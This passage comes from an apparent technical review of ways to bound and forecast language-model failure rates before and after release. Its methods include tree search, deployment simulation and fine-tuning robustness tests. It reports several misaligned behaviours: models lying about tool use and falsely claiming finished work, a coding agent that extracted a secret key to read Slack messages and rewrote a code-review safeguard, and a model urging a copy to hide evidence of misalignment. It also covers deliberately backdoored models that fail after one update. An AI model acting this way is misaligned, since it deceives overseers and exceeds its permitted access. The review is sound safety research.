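The guarantee is unusually broad in some ways. It holds for any language model and however poor the predictor is, although a poor predictor gives less useful bounds. It also holds when later responses depend on earlier ones, as when a user keeps pressing the "regenerate" button. It does require new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and it is slightly weaker than the target. If the target is 90%, N is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest weight that any of them can carry, and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration sample, the guaranteed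 share of prompts for which the bound holds is

0.90 − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / N]

With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ at 5%, this is about 87% if the budget covers every prompt and γ is 1. It is about 72% if the budget is so tight that some prompts each count as ten. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose which prompts to test so that the weights stay small.

A bigger limitation is that the guarantee is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20 is an attack. The bound could be wrong for every attack and still hold for 95% of all prompts, which meets the 90% target. Davidov and colleagues also warn against picking out the prompts with especially high bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold. The 90% guarantee therefore wouldn't apply if the model answered only the prompts that look safest.

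The test of the method used 99,442 sentence openings from a collection built to provoke toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, generated about 30 million completions in total, and a classifier labeled each as toxic or not. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious on this data, and in a separate simulation they missed the target. The results depend on the classifier, since nobody could check millions of completions by hand.

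The experiments didn't reach very rare failures because Davidov and colleagues capped the bounds below 2,400 responses to limit the weights. A prompt with a 90% chance of producing 2,400 responses without a failure has a failure probability of about one in 23,000 per response. Reaching one in a million would require a bound of around 105,000 responses. At its present scale, the method is better suited to flagging risky prompts or limiting retries than to showing that a catastrophic failure is extremely rare.

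### Searching the possible answers to one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for harmful answers to a single prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give the exact failure probability, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

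A partial search still gives a lower bound, because the harmful branches found so far can't add up to more than all the harmful branches. The bound is *sound*, meaning that it is certain to be no higher than the true value, with no confidence level attached. The search goes like this:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and calculate how the tested model's internal activity differs between the two groups.
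2. Give each partial answer a priority that is higher if it is probable and if the model's activity resembles the harmful group.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest priority by each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens.
4. If the scoring rule marks a new branch as harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop extending it. Otherwise, keep it in the search.

The scoring rule has to count an answer as harmful once harmful text appears, whatever comes afterwards. If the measured activity is a bad guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

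Nazeri and colleagues gave both the search and plain sampling a budget of 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was always zero. These are the results at ordinary randomness (a temperature of 1) with the ten most likely tokens:

| Model and request | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
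| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of the same explosive for a bomb | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

For the bomb request, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The upper limits are the standard binomial limits for a test with no observed failures. They are loose because 1,000 tokens allow very few full answers, and the limit for Phi-4 corresponds to just 12. A larger token budget would lower these limits, but only slowly.

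A lower bound can therefore block a release but can't justify one. If a release rule required fewer than one harmful answer per 10 million responses to the bomb request, the search would show that Llama 3.2 3B breaks the rule and would provide the harmful answers as evidence. A bound of zero would show only that the search had found no harmful answers.

The word "sound" also applies only to the arithmetic, not to the scoring rule. For the first three requests, that rule was a list of forbidden words, so a refusal that named a forbidden ingredient would count as harmful. The result also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.2, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, the lower bound for the bomb request fell to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

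In principle, a tree search can also give a sound upper bound by subtracting the total probability of all complete answers known to be safe from 1. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) similarly explores a model's possible outputs to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that it satisfies a safety property on a given prompt. But anything unexplored must count as possibly harmful, so an upper bound of one in a million requires the search to cover all but a millionth of the total probability. That may be feasible for short, predictable outputs, but it is hopeless for pages of free text.

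### What each result covers

| | Extreme-value forecast | Time to the first unsafe response | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | A larger number of prompts from the same source | New prompts from the same source, on average | One prompt with fixed sampling settings |
| Result | An estimate of the worst prompt's failure probability | A lower bound on the number of responses before a failure | A lower bound on the failure probability |
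| Certainty | None guaranteed | About 90% across prompts, less a correction | Complete, under the scoring rule |
| Typical way to mislead | The tail bends, or a rare kind of prompt is missing | The bounds fail for the prompts that matter most | A reader takes a low bound for a low risk |

None of these results can replace another. A bound for one prompt may be of very little use even for the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million responses when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time after one innocent rewording. Only the extreme-value forecast directly accounts for the size of a deployment, but unlike the other two, it has no guarantee.

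None of the three methods can estimate failures in kinds of use that the sample didn't contain. Suppose a developer tests a model on questions from a chat window, and after release a company connects the model to its payroll system. The risk scores, calibration prompts and answer trees from the chat questions don't determine how the model will handle payroll. As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, two models could match on every chat question and differ on payroll, and no method that uses only the chat data could tell them apart.

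Test prompts can resemble real ones overall and still give a poor estimate of rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risk scores. Two very dangerous prompts in every 100,000 would hardly change the average, but they would determine the worst case. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the researchers fitted the forecast only to the mildest type of attack. When other types followed in deployment, the squared forecast error was more than four times as large.

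A developer can adjust the forecast for a change in how common a known kind of prompt is. If high-risk prompts will be at most ten times as common after release as in the test, but otherwise similar, the developer can run the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.5%. If a kind of use never appeared in the test, the test data can't justify any multiplier. The developer has to collect examples of that use or restrict the release to the uses it has sampled.

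## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

A developer can check how good its release tests are by writing down the failure rates it expects, releasing the model and counting the failures. OpenAI did this for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. One forecast was exactly right, and another was too low by a factor of 21. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published that June, gives the forecast and outcome for every behaviour.

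### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each behaviour, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
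5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The forecast was the flagged rate when the new model continued conversations that users had with its predecessor, and the outcome was the flagged rate in the new model's own conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, the predecessor was GPT-5.2.

Because the prompts come from real users, nobody has to guess what people will ask, and the model has few clues that it is being tested. The main simplification is simulating only one reply, which can miss misbehaviour that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

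The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the results describe only part of what people do with these models.

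Eleven of the 20 behaviours were content or conduct that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment or encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine concerned misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of these was *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web.

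### What the forecasts had to beat

A forecast can be accurate simply because little has changed. The researchers therefore compared the simulation with two simpler methods.

The *no-change forecast* assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one did in real use. The other method uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in everyday use, so the researchers converted them. For each behaviour, they fitted the line

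ln q = α ln x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and q is its rate in real use. They then put in GPT-5.4's test result. This is a crude conversion, because each line rests on only three earlier models, and it was possible for only nine of the behaviours.

They registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation predicts the 20 rates better than the no-change forecast.
- It predicts the nine rates that the Challenging Prompts cover better than those prompts do.
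- GPT-5.4 shows no new kind of misalignment in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

To compare two forecasts, they used the logarithmic score. If p is the forecast and q the observed rate, the score is

L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true rate. For rare behaviours, the simulation's score minus the score of a rival forecast b is approximately

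q ln(b/p) + p − b

which is negative when the simulation did better. The researchers averaged this difference over the behaviours. They then reversed its sign for every possible combination of behaviours and counted how often the average came out at least as favourable to the simulation. With nine behaviours there are 512 combinations.

### How the forecasts did

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without having seen them. But they used software that didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

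After collecting the outcomes, the researchers found that they had made two mistakes, both of which favoured the simulation. They had miscalculated the estimates from the Challenging Prompts, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
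| 6 March, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The final figures give some support to the claim that the simulation beats the Challenging Prompts, since only 24 of the 512 combinations were as favourable. The researchers caution against calling this result confirmatory, because the corrections came after they had seen the outcomes. The final figures do not support the claim that the simulation beats the no-change forecast. The forecasts made before the release, the only ones that could have informed the decision, supported neither claim.

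These are the final figures for all 20 behaviours, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
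| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
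| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Voiced awareness of being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools. GPT-5.4 did this more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 and the outcome was 35.2. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

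The result for the no-change forecast depends almost entirely on three behaviours. Multiplied by 100,000, the score differences were about +100 for fabricated facts, −97 for lying about tools and +57 for calculator hacking. The other 17 behaviours together added about +5. Common behaviours dominate the total because the logarithmic score depends on the absolute number of cases. The simulation underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected the total, even though a single extremist reply may do more harm than many needless requests for confirmation.

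The study's most prominent result covers the 13 cases where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Only four of these cases come from GPT-5.4. The other nine come from simulations of earlier releases that the researchers ran retrospectively. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were for extremism, because every model had a perfect score on those prompts and the researchers counted the tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

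The hypothesis about new kinds of misalignment held, since an automated search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. The threshold of 3 in 100,000 comes from the sample size. At a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The researchers allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the total risk of missing one is at most 5%. But this calculation assumes that the search catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is a single retrospective test, in which the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was unusually common in that model, so a rarer or subtler behaviour would be a harder test.

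### Where the errors came from

Outside the hypothesis tests, the study measures error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / outcome, outcome / forecast)

If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The formula fails when a count is zero, so the researchers replaced every rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5 across the releases.

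A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. After release, the researchers could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares simulated and real replies by the same model to the same kind of conversation, so it isolates the error from the simulated environment. The second keeps the environment fixed and changes only the source of the conversations. The two errors can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

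Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. It is encouraging that these errors came mainly from the environment, because a developer can measure environment error before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations, but can't measure in advance how a better model will change users' behaviour.

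Conversations also change while a model is in use. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers based their forecasts on a long period of past conversations, and they now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

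The method is not useful for very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Extreme-value forecasting could in principle cover rarer failures, but it needs a measured risk for each prompt.

### Forecasts by outsiders

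Because only the developer has the private conversations, the researchers tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, forecasts based on WildChat were right about which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

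Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. When the graders didn't have it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for forecasting how agents behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations the user wrote no more than two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

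They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This may mean that both methods detect a general tendency towards misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. The judge might also favour models from its own company, though using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking.

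An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to compare chat models roughly, but a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of 11 is too imprecise for most thresholds.

### Later forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI had already used the method for the next model by the time the study appeared. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies and described the method as experimental. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained that nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation software had changed too much in the meantime.

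The new card gives a forecast of harassment in only 8.6 of every 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably came from changes in the measurement. A developer can avoid this problem by running both the old and new software on the new model's conversations.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mainly forecast changes, by comparing r(5.6 → 5.5) with r(5.5 → 5.5). This removes any environment error that affects both models equally. OpenAI predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many behaviours, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviours would seem to have changed. When GPT-5.5 replayed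 its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be explained by chance.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and databases. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. When a judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the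 time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent came closest to a real check. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in a single sentence that monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed increases "of similar magnitude". This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than the test on GPT-5.4 because OpenAI gives no numbers and some of the replayed conversations came from staff using a near-final version of Sol itself.

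In September, the company used the method for GPT-6 Astra by having it and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn of the same past coding tasks from its staff. A monitor then rated the severity of every turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Neither model reached level 4, which means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

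The 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol correspond to 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%. Astra's advantage is then very unlikely to be chance, but "half as many" is only a rough figure. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Flags for searching for login credentials became more common. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

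OpenAI later ran the same comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a different model from the same generation. GPT-6 Sol drew 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for that reduction, roughly 7% to 57%, is much less reassuring. The company presents both results as evidence about its internal use, because outside customers give the models different work.

Staff may give a stronger model harder tasks, which could raise its flag rate even if it behaves better on every task. Counting flags in real use before and after the switch is therefore not enough to check the Astra forecast. A fairer check would be to replay Astra's real conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and see whether Sol still draws about twice as many serious flags.

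Even that check would depend on the monitor. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that telling real improvement from evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

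### How to score a forecast

The fairest forecast to score is the one that existed when the developer made its decision. For GPT-5.4, those are the forecasts of 6 March, even though the later ones were also made without knowledge of the outcomes.

The next step is to compare the forecast with the no-change forecast on every behaviour, because a high correlation between predicted and real rates can otherwise mean very little. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets their rough order right will produce a high correlation on a logarithmic scale. The study reports a correlation of 0.91 on this scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. In the table for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

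Counting only the behaviours that changed a lot is also misleading. The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the no-change forecast was by definition wrong by at least that factor on all 11. The simulation had the smaller error on only 3 of the other 9 behaviours. A developer who wants to rely on the simulation for large changes should therefore also report how often it predicts a large change that doesn't happen.

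For a release decision, a forecast that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high, but the study's error measure treats them alike. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low: calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experiences. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 in 100,000 for emotional reliance, the forecast of 10.6 would have been within the limit, but the real rate of 32.1 would have exceeded it.

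Some forecast errors are due to chance. If a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies and the developer replays 200,000 conversations, it will find four cases on average, but anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. The forecast could therefore be four times too low even if the simulation were perfect, so readers need to know the number of cases behind each rate.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produces both the predicted and the observed failure rates. If it misses four out of five false claims both before and after release, the two rates can match while the true rate is about five times as high, and only human labels would reveal the error.

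## Predicting whether a property survives pressure or further training

A failure rate measured in a release test may become inaccurate once someone changes the model. Developers keep updating models after release, and customers often *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on examples from their own work.

Even harmless training data can remove a property. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary instructions with example answers. The models complied with more than 52% of harmful requests in every condition, including when the researchers picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so a small change can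 undo it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly, so passing a test after a short update is weak evidence that a model would pass after a slightly longer one.

### Identical behaviour before an update, different behaviour after it

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that testing a model's answers can't show whether it will stay aligned after an update. They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an answer y that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned if it produces none of these pairs. One training step on a set of examples V changes the weights θ to

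θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L is the training loss and α is the step size. The model is robust to V if it stays aligned after one such step, whatever the step size. The theorem states that for almost any choice of O and V, a robust model has a twin that gives the same answer to every input but produces a forbidden answer after one step. Even unlimited questions can't distinguish them.

A two-layer network shows how this is possible. Each layer is a single number, and the network multiplies its input by both. It returns its input unchanged whether the layers are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. One training step of size 0.01, on an example where the input 1 should give 2, changes each layer in proportion to the size of the other. The first network ends up with layers of 1.01 and 1.01, and returns about 1.02 for an input of 1. The second ends up with 10.001 and 0.2, and returns about 2.00.

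In a real network, each layer is a matrix, a large table of numbers. Inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged:

W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x

But it does change the effect of a training step, and Bakman and colleagues prove that some choice of A makes one step produce a given forbidden answer. A network with a wider layer can hide more forbidden answers this way.

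The proof assumes that the update changes only the last two layers, that these layers are linear, and that the loss is the squared error, although Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other losses. It also assumes that the model makes some error on the update examples, and that its internal representations of those examples and of the forbidden input are related but don't point in exactly the same direction. These conditions are mild. The more important limit is that the theorem proves only that such twins exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about models that recognise tests has the same limit.

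To find out whether real language models can have this flaw, Bakman and colleagues built it into Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights and to misbehave after one step on 32 harmless instructions. They did this separately for refusing harmful requests, answering honestly and keeping facts private. These are the results for Llama:

| Training step on | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Recall of private facts |
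|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| The same 32 instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The unmodified Llama gave safe answers to at least 97% of the same harmful requests after each of these updates. A developer who tried an update on maths problems would have missed the flaw in the sabotaged model, so a trial update is informative only about similar updates.

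Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises naturally. Their result rules out only tests that query a model with fixed weights. A developer can still update a copy of the model and test the copy, or examine the model's internal activity.

### Applying the update and testing again

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, used the direct approach on image generators. They compared 11 methods for preventing a version of Stable Diffusion from producing unsafe images, such as nudity or violence. They fine-tuned each protected model on harmless pictures and then tested it again. Their robustness score is

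R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in the model's harmfulness score. SPQR combines R with safety before the update, adherence to the prompt and image quality. R isn't a prediction, because computing it requires running the fine-tuning.

Safety before the update was a poor predictor of robustness. The method ScissorHands scored 0.996 for safety but 0.477 for robustness, while RECE scored 0.938 for safety and 0.980 for robustness. Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Robustness to one kind of update was a better predictor of robustness to another. The correlation between robustness after fine-tuning on general images and after fine-tuning with captions in other languages is about 0.72. With only 11 methods, both figures are rough. Image quality improved in every case, so a developer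 who checked only image quality would have thought the updates had gone well.

The robustness scores are hard to interpret because they don't fit the published formula. Under the formula, a model that doesn't change scores 0.5. The method SalUn had a harmfulness score of 0.2 out of 100 before fine-tuning, so it could hardly become less harmful, and its robustness score could not exceed about 0.55. Its published robustness scores are 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after a lighter kind. A release rule should therefore use the rates of harmful images before and after the update instead of a threshold on the robustness score.

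A developer can test an update in advance only if it knows roughly what the update will be. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model on anything. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore tells developers to consider the whole range of versions that others could make, and treats worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before such a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running these tests before release.

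People who test their own defences also tend to report overly optimistic results. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests, papers on defences often report that a model withstood thousands of hostile training steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

### Predicting fragility from a model's internal activity

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that developers can compute without any fine-tuning. It requires access to the model's internal activity and to its base version, meaning the model before it learned to act as an assistant. The method has five steps:

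1. Give both versions 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and record their activity at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the direction in which activity varies much more in the finished model than in the base version.
3. Measure how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie along that direction, in standard deviations. This is d.
4. Reduce the result if the direction is close to the *refusal direction*, the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and on harmless requests.
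5. Add up the layers, giving later ones more weight.

For a model with L layers, the score is

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − |c_ℓ|)

where c_ℓ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions at layer ℓ. A higher score is supposed to mean that refusals are more fragile.

Lee and colleagues ranked 16 models by this score and tested the prediction on seven, for refusals only. They fine-tuned each model on up to 200 harmless examples and then gave it 50 harmful requests. Two of the seven had complied with many harmful requests from the start, which leaves five useful cases:

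| Model | Score | Complied before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The main finding is that Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one of the five models still refusing some requests after 200 examples. This was a weak test, because a useless score would have had a one-in-five chance of ranking Gemma lowest. Gemma also complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, so the prediction looks good only at 200. The results after five examples offer some further support, since the model with the highest score failed first. Lee and colleagues accept that the score isn't a calibrated forecast. The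 differences hardly matter for a release decision, because a model that complies with 68% of harmful requests is no more acceptable than one that complies with all of them.

Internal activity seems more informative after the update. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculated an internal measure called retention for 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight models. Versions with lower retention complied with more harmful requests, and the rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance ranged from −0.69 to −0.93, depending on the model. Retention could help a developer check an update, but it doesn't predict what an update will do.

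### Predicting resistance from the values a model will learn

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) make their prediction before a model learns the property. They start from an *alignment target*, the list of values a developer plans to train into a model, and suggest that the model will keep these values better if they fit together well.

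To measure this, they prompt the model to give answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. The difference in average internal activity between the two gives a vector for that value, E(v). The *coherence* of a target with n values is the average similarity between all pairs of vectors:

C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(E(vᵢ), E(vⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Liu and colleagues took 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. They made 64 targets of six values each and trained a separate copy of the model Qwen-3-8B on each target. They gave every copy 300 situations that tested its values. In a second round, they inserted a reply that went against those values, as if the model had already written it, and had the user ask for more. They measured robustness as how often a copy that had followed its values in the first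 round still did so in the second, adjusted for how well it had followed them initially.

The rank correlation between coherence and robustness was 0.43 across 64 targets, a figure so high that chance alone would rarely produce it. When Liu and colleagues replaced coherence with the similarity of the values' written descriptions, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be chance. Two other ways of scoring robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 with coherence.

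This is much better evidence than a comparison of five models, but it comes from one small model under one kind of pressure, and the experiment didn't test further training. The choice of targets may also have raised the correlation. Liu and colleagues generated 100,000 random targets, divided the range of coherence into four equal bands and drew 16 targets from each. Very coherent and very incoherent targets were therefore more common in the experiment than among the original 100,000, and a wider spread usually makes a correlation stronger.

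### What a correlation of 0.43 means for one model

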